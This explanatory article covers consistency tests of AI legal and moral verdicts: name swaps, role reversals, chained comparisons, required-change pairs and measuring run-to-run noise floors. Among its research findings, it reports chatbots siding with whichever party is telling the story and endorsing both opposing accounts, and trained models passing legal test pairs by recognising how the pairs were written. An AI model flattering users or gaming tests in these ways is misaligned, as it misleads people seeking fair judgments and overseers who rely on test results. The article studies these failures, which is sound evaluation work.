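# Symmetry, transitivity and counterfactual-swap tests on AI moral and legal verdicts

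## Judging a verdict that has no answer key

Consistency tests check the moral and legal verdicts of AI systems for errors when there is no agreed correct answer. The tester gives a system several related cases and checks whether its verdicts fit together. A verdict here is any decision on a case: a label such as "guilty", a sentence length, an allocation of blame, or a choice between two acts. In an invented example, a case file describes a man with one earlier conviction who broke a stranger's jaw outside a bar. The system proposes 14 months in prison when the defendant is named Peter Hansen and 20 months when he is named Yusuf Demir. The two files are otherwise identical, so although a court could defend 14 months for such an assault, and perhaps 20, it could not defend the difference.

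Few institutions let an AI system decide a case alone, but many people now take drafts or advice from one. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, has opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system drafts the award, and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. It had not yet issued a first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Courts mostly use AI to support judges' work rather than to reach verdicts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 502 US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in judicial work and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, most often for legal research.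 Judicial codes of conduct forbid judges to let AI make the decision, according to Law360's *What's Holding Back More Judges From Using AI*, but some judges and court staff have begun trying it as an aid in debt-collection matters, according to Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*. No such rule applies to private quarrels. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations with the company's chatbot sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships. One common failing in the relationship conversations was that Claude agreed outright that the absent party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. For ChatGPT, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, or more than 45 million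 a day.

### Why accuracy cannot be scored

People usually test a system by comparing its answers with an answer key. For example, they can test a spam filter on ten thousand emails that people have already sorted. But for decisions about sentencing, bail and blame, every candidate answer key is flawed.

Competent judges disagree, which is why appeal courts exist. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran one of their tests on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and observed that national courts had already heard all of them. Moral theories differ more deeply than judges do. Someone who adds up the harm on each side of a quarrel may blame a different person than someone who asks who broke a promise, and neither has made a mistake that the other could point to. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van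 Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) connect this to testing. If rewording an arithmetic problem changes a model's answer, the tester can treat the change as scatter around a true value, but a moral verdict has no agreed value for the answers to scatter around.

Some legal decisions rest on a prediction, and outcomes can confirm or refute only some of those predictions. A court that keeps a defendant in jail because he would probably offend again never finds out whether he would have. Data on reoffending come only from the people whom courts released, and courts chose those people partly because they looked safe.

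A tester could instead use past rulings as the answer key and score a system by how close it comes to the sentences that human judges imposed. But the judges may have had the bias that the tester is looking for. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) cite empirical research in which defendants' ethnicity, gender or lack of a lawyer affected what human courts decided. A system that copied such rulings exactly would get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues tested 16 language models on variants of 1,100 Chinese court documents and found that more accurate predictions went together with stronger bias. One would expect this if some of the rulings in the answer key were biased, although a correlation cannot establish the cause. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er raised a similar worry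 about the AI arbitrator, because the association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards that reflect the habits of the people who wrote them.

Comparing a model's verdicts with an unbiased answer key can still miss unequal treatment. Hu and colleagues give a made-up case in which the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is off by 50 months for each group, so comparing error sizes shows no difference between them, even though the predicted sentence is 100 months longer for women.

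### The form of a consistency check

A tester who does not know the right answer to either of two cases may still know how the two right answers must be related. Fluri and colleagues put this in a general form. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be cases and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the right verdicts on them, which nobody knows. The tester looks for a relation $P$ between cases and a relation $Q$ between verdicts such that

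$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

A rule of this kind, stated before the test begins, is a test relation. In the assault pair, $P$ is "same conduct, same evidence, same record, different name" and $Q$ is "same sentence". Writing $f(x)$ for the system's verdict on case $x$, the system is consistent with the rule if its own verdicts obey it too:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

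Suppose that $P$ holds for some cases and the system's verdicts violate $Q$. If every one of those verdicts were right, they would be the $y$'s, and the $y$'s satisfy $Q$. So at least one verdict is wrong, but the argument doesn't show which. Hansen's 14 months may be wrong, or Demir's 20, or both if the right sentence was 17.

A consistency test can also require one answer to be at least as high as another, rather than equal to it. A forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whether or not the first estimate was any good. Fluri and colleagues tested a similar ordering on bail decisions and found that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes refused a suspect bail but granted it when they made his criminal record worse.

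Fluri and colleagues' most striking application is to chess, because the engine they tested is stronger than any human who might check its evaluations. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game. They gave the engine, Leela Chess Zero, 200,000 such positions along with rotated and mirrored copies. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the positions, and in one of the worst examples the estimated chance of winning moved by 69%. A difference that large shows that the engine badly misjudged at least one of the two boards, even if nobody knows the position's true value.

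Failing one of these tests shows that at least one verdict is wrong, but passing doesn't show that the verdicts are right. A judge who gives every defendant twenty years would pass the name test. Inferring an error from inconsistent verdicts also assumes that a right verdict exists, which is disputed in ethics.

### The ancestor in software engineering

Programmers faced the same difficulty long before anyone asked a computer to judge blame. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs without an oracle and gave the method its name.

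One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The program returns a route from *c* to *a* that passes through *d* and *b* and has length 34. In a large network, nobody can check by hand that this is the shortest route. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from *a* to *c* must also be 34, so the tester runs the program again with the endpoints reversed. The tester can also ask for the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, which must add up to 34 because *b* lies on the route. The program had one faulty line, and these follow-up runs together exposed the fault.

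The rule that links the runs is a metamorphic relation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set $R \subset X^n \times Y^n$, where $X$ holds the possible inputs and $Y$ the possible outputs. The set contains every allowed combination of $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and a failure is any combination outside it. The form with $P$ and $Q$ is one way to specify such a set, and Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as an instance of metamorphic testing. Unlike most earlier work, they test cases where the correct answer is beyond human knowledge rather than just difficult to obtain.

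These tests are attractive in practice because a tester writes the relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs without labeling them, as Terragni (2026) stresses in *From Untestable to Testable*. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) turned 36 relations into about 560,000 tests of three language models. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and up to 80% for individual relations. But when the group checked 937 of the failures by hand, only around 62% were real faults. The rest included cases where the edit had accidentally changed the text's meaning, or where the two outputs differed in a way that a reader would accept.

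That figure matters for law and morals. Whether two stories describe the same wrong is a judgment, unlike the mathematical fact that a number and its negative have the same square. If the tester judges wrongly, $P$ does not hold and the "violation" is not evidence of an error. Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to rules that hold without exception, accepting that they would find fewer errors.

### Three families of test

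An *identity swap* changes who a party is (name, sex, ethnicity or status) but keeps the conduct and the evidence the same. For example, Hansen becomes Demir. In a *role reversal*, the parties trade positions, so that the one who acted becomes the one acted on, or the other side tells the story. If Ann read Ben's messages in the first version, Ben read Ann's in the second. *Chained comparisons* link verdicts on pairs of acts. To be consistent, a system that judges a burglary worse than a fraud, and the fraud worse than a punch, must judge the burglary worse than the punch.

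An identity swap requires the verdict to stay the same when the name changes. If $s$ is the operation that replaces the name, the test relation is $f(s(x)) = f(x)$. This is the simplest relation to write down, but replacing a name can change more than the tester intended. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, used two names for each group of patients. One model, gemma3, seemed to rate the pain of every minority patient above that of a White man. The whole effect came from one White man's name, Greg Baker, which scored 7.67, while the other names, including the second White man's, scored between 7.73 and 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name, the audit would have reported the effect of that name as a racial difference.

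Exchanging the two people in a story must also exchange them in the verdict. If $r$ exchanges Ann and Ben, then $f(r(x)) = r(f(x))$. Where Ann was at fault for reading Ben's messages, Ben must now be at fault for reading hers. A verdict of "both at fault" should stay the same. When the facts stay fixed and only the teller changes, the same person must still be blamed, so the wording of the answer has to reverse. A chatbot that tells Ann "you did nothing wrong" should tell Ben, on his account of the same events, that he did something wrong.

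An identity swap therefore cannot replace a role reversal. A chatbot that sides with whoever is typing passes every identity swap, since it sides with Hansen and Demir alike, but it fails a role reversal, where the other party to the quarrel does the typing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models endorsed both opposing accounts in nearly half of the cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

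Chained comparisons need at least three verdicts to produce a conflict, because any two of them are consistent with each other. Here the conflict appears only when the AI also judges the punch worse than the burglary. As before, at least one of the three comparisons must then be wrong, provided that "worse than" is transitive.

A *flip* is a pair of cases whose verdicts differ when they should match under the test relation, and the *flip rate* is the share of tested pairs that flip. For a role reversal, the tester first translates the verdict back, from "you" and "the other person" into Ann and Ben, or from names into roles, and then counts flips in the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum before and after various edits. The flip rate was 24.3% when the edit changed the narrative point of view but kept the conflict the same, and 7.5%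 for trivial edits such as changing the time of day.

Such figures depend on what counts as a change. Hu and colleagues count a flip whenever the model's output differs at all, then average the rates over the characteristics they altered, giving more weight to those with more usable cases. Changes are harder to classify in free-text advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort a sample of 100 free-form answers, weighted toward ambiguous ones, into five categories of blame. The two chose the same category 66.1% of the time and agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame at all. A tester who uses all five categories will therefore record some flips that are only disagreements about labels.

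The flip rate also doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. If twenty swaps change the sentence, the rate is the same whether all twenty lengthen it or ten lengthen it and ten shorten it, but only the first pattern suggests prejudice. Hu and colleagues therefore measure inconsistency and bias separately, and use "bias" only for changes that lean systematically one way.

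## Stating what must stay the same and what must change

Any two case files differ in something, so someone can always explain away a difference between two verdicts. If a system gives an unemployed burglar a longer sentence than an employed one, its vendor may say that steady work lowers the risk of another offense. If the sentence is shorter, the vendor may say that he stole out of need. Either reason may be sincere, but no system can fail a test that accepts both. Before running a model, testers therefore have to decide, and write down, which differences may affect the verdict. A *relevant difference* is one that a defensible legal rule or moral principle allows to change the verdict. Deciding which differences are relevant is itself a legal or moral judgment, which testers cannot settle by experiment.

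### Like cases and relevant differences

Consistency tests apply the old precept of justice that we should treat like cases alike and different cases differently. In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) argued that this precept is "an empty form" until someone says which resemblances matter, since any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. A court would act unjustly if it punished red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, or if it refused to distinguish sane killers from insane ones, but we can't tell from the precept alone that sanity matters and hair color doesn't.

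Hart thought that a judge who applies a law can find the relevant differences in the law itself. Applying the law against murder justly means applying it to everyone who did what it forbids, and to no one else. But a law can't be used to decide whether it is itself just, and people may disagree about that as deeply as their moral outlooks differ. Sometimes the law's purpose settles which differences are relevant, as when officials who hand out poor relief have to consider how much each claimant needs.

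A tester can thus take the relevant differences in a sentencing test from the statute, but no statute supplies them for blame in a private quarrel. The statute may also be unjust, and Hart pointed out that officials can administer an unjust law justly. His example was a law that kept nonwhite people out of public parks, in a country where courts punished only those who had broken it, and only after a fair trial. An AI judge that enforced such a law to the letter would pass every test whose relevant differences came from that law. Precedent makes it harder still to list the relevant differences. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* observes that a court following precedent sometimes deems two different cases alike because doing so serves some other goal.

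The moral philosopher R. M. Hare built a similar requirement, which he called *universalizability*, into the meaning of moral words. If two situations share all their universal properties, anyone who judges them differently contradicts himself. Universal properties are those a speaker can state without naming anyone. According to New World Encyclopedia's *R. M. Hare*, a moral judgment must describe its situation without proper names. "Hansen may break his promises but Demir may not" is therefore not a moral view, unless the speaker can point to a difference between the two men other than who they are. The profile *Richard Hare* gives an example with reversed roles. If it is wrong for Ann to break a particular promise to Ben, it must be wrong for Ben to break the same promise to Ann if they trade places and everything else stays the same.

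Universalizability supports swapping names and reversing roles, but not every identity swap. The rule that people of Demir's ethnicity deserve longer sentences can be stated without naming anyone, so a judge who applied it to everyone would meet the requirement. Hare thought that most people would drop such a rule once they imagined living under it as a member of that group, but he conceded that a fanatic might not. A tester who swaps ethnicity or sex therefore also needs the premise that these differences are irrelevant. In criminal law, that premise usually comes from the statute or the constitution.

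Peter Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, went further than Hart and argued that lawyers should stop talking about equality altogether. Deciding who is alike requires some outside value, such as the rule that punishment should fit the harm and the guilt. Westen argued that such a rule settles each case directly, so the demand for equal treatment adds nothing. In the assault pair, by this argument, if 14 months is the right sentence for the assault, Demir's 20 months is too long, whatever Hansen got.

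Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself. He argued that it is still necessary because no other concept implies that treating people differently matters. Other critics objected that Westen's analysis would dispose of legal rules along with equality.

The assault pair suggests a more practical reply. Statutes usually set a range of sentences rather than a single right one. If the law allows 12 to 24 months for this assault, neither 14 nor 20 breaks the rule about assaults. Westen could answer that the system broke a different rule, the one against counting ethnicity. But nobody can see that without comparing Demir's file with Hansen's. A tester therefore needs the comparison as evidence, even if Westen is right that it adds no standard of its own, and doesn't have to settle whether consistency has value in itself.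 Westen is still right that judging the pair depends mostly on outside values, which is a good reason to write them down.

### Four kinds of test relation

Once testers have listed the relevant differences, they can state how the verdict on each edited case must relate to the original verdict. Four kinds of relation cover the usual edits.

A *no-change* relation extends the rule for identity swaps to any edit $\tau$ that changes nothing relevant: $f(\tau(x)) = f(x)$. A thief's sentence must not depend on whether he finished school, and the blame for a private quarrel must not depend on the day of the week. The tester can also keep every fact and change only the wording. Fluri and colleagues did this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights and a small classifier that predicted whether a state had violated someone's rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction.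 But when they reworded the fact the classifier weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, against 7% of the "violation" predictions.

*Exchange with the roles* is the relation for role reversals, $f(r(x)) = r(f(x))$. If the system blames Ann for reading Ben's messages, it must blame Ben when they trade places. The relation also covers divided fault in law. If the system assigns 70% of the fault for a collision to the driver who ran a red light and 30% to the one who was speeding, it must swap their shares when the drivers trade places.

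Some edits may change the verdict *in one direction only*. If $x'$ is worse than $x$ in a relevant respect and otherwise the same, then $f(x') \geq f(x)$, where a higher value means a harsher verdict. A further conviction may lengthen a burglar's sentence or leave it unchanged, but may not shorten it. Someone who breaks a promise out of laziness can't deserve less blame than someone who breaks the same promise to take a child to the hospital. The tester doesn't need to decide how far the verdict should move.

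A *required change* applies when the edit adds or removes something the verdict depends on, so that $f(\tau(x)) \neq f(x)$. A man who takes a coat from a restaurant is a thief if he knows it belongs to someone else, but not if he honestly mistakes it for his own. Ben wrongs Ann if he promises her his car and then lends it to somebody else, unless she had already released him from the promise.

Testers may disagree about whether an edit should change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added self-criticism to people's accounts of their own quarrels, and the models then blamed the narrators more. A tester who treats self-criticism as tone will count those changes as flips, while one who treats it as a confession will count them as responses to evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore separated edits that add information from edits that preserve the dilemma. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a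 test set on the enforcement of environmental law, specifies the expected conclusion for every pair. Each pair presents a case once with the original legal provision and once with an altered one, and the expected conclusion stays the same where the alteration has no bearing on the case.

### The bail experiment

In a 2023 bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested for change in one direction only. They took 1,560 suspects from records that the news organization ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. For each suspect they wrote ten altered records, five milder and five worse. Each alteration changed one or two of four entries: the charge and the numbers of earlier crimes, juvenile misdemeanors and juvenile felonies. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to reason about each record and decide whether to release the suspect on bail.

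They chose to ask about release because nobody could defend releasing a suspect for having committed an additional crime. Earlier studies had asked people and models whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years, but the relation might not hold for that question. Beyond some number of offenses, one more might conceivably lower the true chance that he commits another.

With the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) at zero, the answer moved in the wrong direction on at least one altered record for 78 of the 1,560 suspects (5%). Only ten cases were outright reversals. In three, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, and in seven it granted bail on the original record but refused it on a milder one. The rest involved an "undecided" answer, such as refusing bail on the original record but being undecided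 on a worse one. At a temperature of 0.5, the number of such suspects fell to 21, with one outright reversal in each direction. Since one bad answer in ten was enough to count a suspect, the flip rate over all pairs was probably well below 5%.

Fluri and colleagues attribute the low figure to how few entries each record has. A model can handle such short records with a simple rule, and simple rules give mostly consistent answers whether or not they are good law. GPT-3.5-turbo is outdated and nobody seems to have published a rerun on a later model, so the figure is of historical interest. The design also has a gap that would matter for any model, because one that refused bail to every suspect would have had no violations.

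### The judge who always convicts

A judge who says "guilty" in every case, like one who gives every defendant twenty years, passes every no-change test. He also passes every test that requires only that the verdict not become milder, because his verdict never changes. A mediator who always blames both parties equally passes every role-reversal test. In symbols, if $f(x) = c$ for every case, then $f(\tau(x)) = f(x)$ and $f(x') \geq f(x)$ always hold, and $f(r(x)) = r(f(x))$ holds whenever exchanging the parties leaves $c$ unchanged. Such a judge fails only tests that require the verdict to change.

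Some AI systems come close to this judge. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested models on 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts. A model that other researchers had trained on invented acquittals said "guilty" in 83% of the cases where the court had acquitted. Two commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, did so in 60% and 77% of these cases, even when the prompt took them through the elements of the offense, possible justifications and personal culpability. Jeong and Lee blame the models' training texts, which describe the facts from the prosecution's side and mostly end in conviction.

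An error rate on acquittals still doesn't show whether a model overlooks evidence or just prefers to convict, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROSE* that a single prediction can't show this either. They built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. The two cases in a pair concern the same charge and share nearly all their facts, but they differ in one decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them. A model that outputs "guilty" for both fails the pair, although it would pass a no-change test.

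The tester needs both halves of the pair, because trying to correct one bias can produce the other. Jeong and Lee had a second copy of the model act as a defense lawyer and challenge each step toward conviction. With the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of acquitted defendants whom the system found guilty fell from 84% to 17%, but the share of guilty defendants whom it acquitted rose from 10% to 31%. When they added the lawyer to the model trained on invented acquittals, it acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants in another set of cases.

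Models can also learn to pass required-change tests without learning the law. After Wang and colleagues trained two open models on their pairs, the models gave the right verdict in almost 99% of new cases built the same way. The researchers then removed the decisive evidence from cases in other collections, or left only the accusation. The trained models still found the charge established in 94% to 97% of these cases. They had probably learned to recognize how the researchers wrote the pairs.

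Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, score the two demands separately. Over edits that alter nothing relevant, they measure invariance, and over edits that alter something relevant, they measure change alignment:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau(x)) = f(x)\}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Align}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau(x)) \neq f(x)\}\big].$$

Each is the share of pairs on which the model gives the result the relation requires. The judge who always convicts scores 1 on invariance and 0 on change alignment. But change alignment counts any change as a success, even a wrong one, such as a switch from theft to robbery when the new fact turns the theft into a fraud. To catch that error, the tester has to know the right verdict on the altered case. The tester can often know this even where sentencing has no answer key, by choosing an alteration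 that settles whether the charge holds.

Testers can also alter the law and leave the facts alone. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) revised criminal statutes in 31 ways, for example by widening an offense, dropping a condition or shifting the penalty. The models they tested were reliable where the verdict should stay the same but struggled where it should change, as one would expect if their verdicts depended little on the revision. Language models adapted better only when the revision concerned the penalty. All the models did worse when a revision was implicit in the phrasing than when it was explicit, and Han and colleagues suspect that the models match keywords.

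Newer commercial models may share some of this weakness. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right on all twenty cases about long-settled contract doctrine but on only seven of ten involving a 2018 amendment to India's Specific Relief Act. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Replacing the legal provision

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested small open models by keeping the facts of a case and replacing the legal provision. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The model has to say whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. For US Supreme Court opinions, the researchers replaced the area of law, and for confidentiality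 agreements, they replaced the obligation that the contract might contain.

In many of these cases the right answer to both questions is the same, so an unchanged verdict doesn't show whether the model applied the provision. Sadhu and colleagues also ran the test on cases where exactly one of the two right answers is "yes". A model that applies the provision must change its verdict in all of them. The five models changed their verdict in 21.4% to 53.3% of the pairs on the human rights cases, and in 33.3% to 66.7% on the Supreme Court cases. On the contracts, six models changed their verdict in 50.0% to 66.7% of the pairs.

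Deciding every verdict by coin toss would change it in half of such pairs, and on the human rights cases even the best model barely exceeded that. But the models weren't guessing, because on the question about Article 8 alone, four of the five were right in 67% to 89% of the cases they answered. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that a model may name the provision as a formality at the start and then decide from the facts, largely regardless of the provision. When the prompt told the models to name the governing authority, they named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, so someone reading only the reasoning would often have noticed nothing wrong.

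Some of the changes may have had little to do with the law. When the researchers reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts changed. For Llama-3-8B, replacing the article changed 21.4% of verdicts, not much more than the 14.8% changed by rewording the question. The samples were small (30 cases per model for the two courts and 10 to 12 for the contracts) and the models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading systems. Replacing an article also changes the whole question, so an unchanged verdict may come from a general impression that the state behaved badly rather than from a failure to read the article.

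Another task in the same study shows why the expected relation has to be stated first. The models had to pick the correct holding of a US court decision from five options, and the researchers replaced the name of the precedent in the text with "Doe v. Roe". The choice changed in 0% to 21.7% of cases, depending on the model. The surrounding text and the five options stayed the same, and they may have been enough to identify the right holding. If so, the choice should not change, and the model with 0% did best. Someone who expects the answer to depend on the precedent would instead find these rates worryingly low.

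### A specification for a burglary test

An invented burglary illustrates a written specification. Carl climbs through a kitchen window at night and takes jewelry worth €4,000 while Daniel keeps watch outside. Both are 25, each has one earlier conviction for burglary, and the police arrest them the next day. The system proposes a prison sentence for each. Most of the excluded and required features below come from lists that Chen, Cai and colleagues drew up for Chinese criminal law, so a tester in another country would have to check every row against local statutes and sentencing rules.

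| Status of the feature | Edit to the case | What the sentences must do |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by law | Carl's name now suggests another ethnicity | Both stay the same |
| Excluded by law | Carl has a university degree | Both stay the same |
| Excluded by law | The trial attracts publicity | Both stay the same |
| Excluded by law | The file tells the same events in another order | Both stay the same |
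| Required by law | Daniel climbs in and Carl keeps watch | The two sentences trade places |
| Required by law | The jewelry is worth €40,000 | Neither may fall |
| Required by law | Carl has three earlier convictions for burglary | Carl's may not fall |
| Required by law | Carl turns himself in that night | Carl's may not rise |
| Required by law | The men flee before they can take anything | Neither may rise |
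| Required by law | Daniel believed that Carl lived there and had lost his key | Daniel must go free |
| In dispute | Carl's earlier conviction is for drunk driving | Record any change, but do not count it as a flip |
| In dispute | The resident is 85 and frail | Record any change, but do not count it as a flip |

The two rows are disputed because of problems with the lists. Chen, Cai and colleagues count recidivism as relevant and "prior unrelated behavior" as irrelevant, but a conviction for drunk driving could fall under either. They also exclude the victim's attributes, although many courts punish a burglar more severely for choosing a frail victim.

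A system that gave every burglar 18 months would pass every row of the table except the one about Daniel's belief, which requires the verdict to change. A good specification needs several such rows. For instance, if the local statute sets a higher minimum sentence when the stolen property is worth more than a certain amount, the tester can choose a base sentence below that minimum so that the row about the jewelry also requires a change.

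The tester also has to say how far apart two prison sentences can be and still count as the same. If the system proposes 14 months for a file on Monday and 15 months for the identical file on Tuesday, a one-month gap between Carl and the same defendant under a different name is not evidence of prejudice.

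## Separating a changed verdict from random variation

If a system can give different verdicts on the same case, some of the flips in a swap test would have happened without the swap. When 8% of verdicts change after a tester changes the defendant's name, the tester can't tell how many of those changes the name caused without knowing the *noise floor*. This is the flip rate when the system receives the same case again, or a copy with only a trivial edit.

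### Why one file gets two verdicts

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. At a higher temperature, the software draws less probable tokens more often. If "guilty" has a probability of 70% when the model states its verdict, the model convicts in about seven runs out of ten. When a model reasons before it decides, random draws much earlier in the answer can also affect the verdict. A run that opens with the victim's injuries may end differently from one that opens with the defendant's alibi.

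Identical files often get different answers on a shared server, even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. Willison reports on his blog that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found this to be the main cause of the variation, because the load on a server changes from one request to the next. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all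 1,000 texts were identical.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Verdicts on hard cases should therefore vary most. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented and put each to three models 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared some of the opposing answers and found no unsound analysis; the models had just weighed the arguments differently between runs.

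Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still vary between runs. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study of judgments about persuasive replies, GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs on 89.8% of the items.

### Measuring the noise floor

Suppose that a model says "guilty" on a file with probability $p$ on each call, and that the calls are independent. Two calls disagree if the first is "guilty" and the second is not, or the other way around. Each of these has probability $p(1-p)$, so

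$$\Pr(\text{two calls disagree}) = 2p(1-p).$$

A model that convicts in nine runs out of ten ($p = 0.9$) will give different verdicts on 18% of pairs of identical cases. This rate peaks at 50% when $p = 0.5$ and falls to about 2% at $p = 0.99$.

The tester can't observe $p$ but can run the file $R$ times and count the "guilty" verdicts. If $k$ runs return "guilty", then $k(R-k)$ of the $R(R-1)/2$ possible pairs of runs disagree. With nine "guilty" verdicts in ten runs, that is 9 pairs out of 45, or 20%. The average of this percentage over all the files is the noise floor. For prison sentences, the tester can also use the repeated runs to decide how large a gap to tolerate. If nearly all repeats fall within two months of each other, the tester can count only larger gaps as flips.

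In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's medical decisions change when the same case is rerun. Auditors need this noise floor when they swap patients' ethnicity or insurance, much as legal testers swap defendants' names. The study ran sixteen invented patients through one model ten times each, and the model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between repeat runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained the ranking. A tester therefore can't use a floor measured on another model, or even on another question put to the same model.

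Testing at temperature zero doesn't solve the problem either. It eliminated random variation in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machine, but a model on a commercial server still gave different answers to the same input in 2.3% of comparisons. If the deployed system uses a higher temperature, a test at zero also doesn't measure how that system behaves. For example, a model that convicts on a case file 51% of the time at the higher temperature would convict every time at zero. Changing a name in the file might lower the 51% to only 49%, but at zero it would change the verdict in every run.

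Repeated runs don't measure flips caused by changes in wording. A new name changes the text as well as the identity, and a model may react to any change in the text, so the tester also needs control pairs with trivial edits. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, ran 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant", and about 5% of them flipped. They used 5% as the noise floor for all eleven of their models. But Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on only 1.3% of the real swaps, so its own floor was probably far below 5%, and testing it against the pooled figure could miss an effect.

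The order in which the prompt lists the possible verdicts also matters. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models whether they approved of an act and, separately, whether they opposed it, varying whether "yes" came first or second. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward whichever option came last. If Hansen's file always lists prison first and Demir's always lists it last, a tester will mistake the effect of the order for prejudice. The tester should randomize the order from case to case and keep it the same within each pair, or run every pair in both orders.

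Randomizing the order doesn't remove every pull. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no pull toward either word, but it showed a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. That pull was sometimes weaker with other labels and reasoning settings, but it never fell below 0.16. In a name-swap test, such a pull affects both files in the same way, but it can still hide a bias by pushing both verdicts so far to one side that the name no longer makes a difference.

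### Why a flip rate at the floor proves little

Comparing the flip rate for swapped pairs with the floor can miss a real effect of the swap. Suppose that the system sends Hansen to prison with probability 0.5 and Demir, on the same facts, with probability 0.6. The two verdicts differ in $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 50\%$ of pairs. Two runs of Hansen's file also differ 50% of the time, so the flip rate equals the floor even though Demir is ten percentage points more likely to go to prison.

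Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the general relation for verdicts with two possible values. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the noise floors of the two versions of a file and $\delta$ the difference that the swap makes to the probability of prison. The expected flip rate is then

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0 + f_1) + \delta^2.$$

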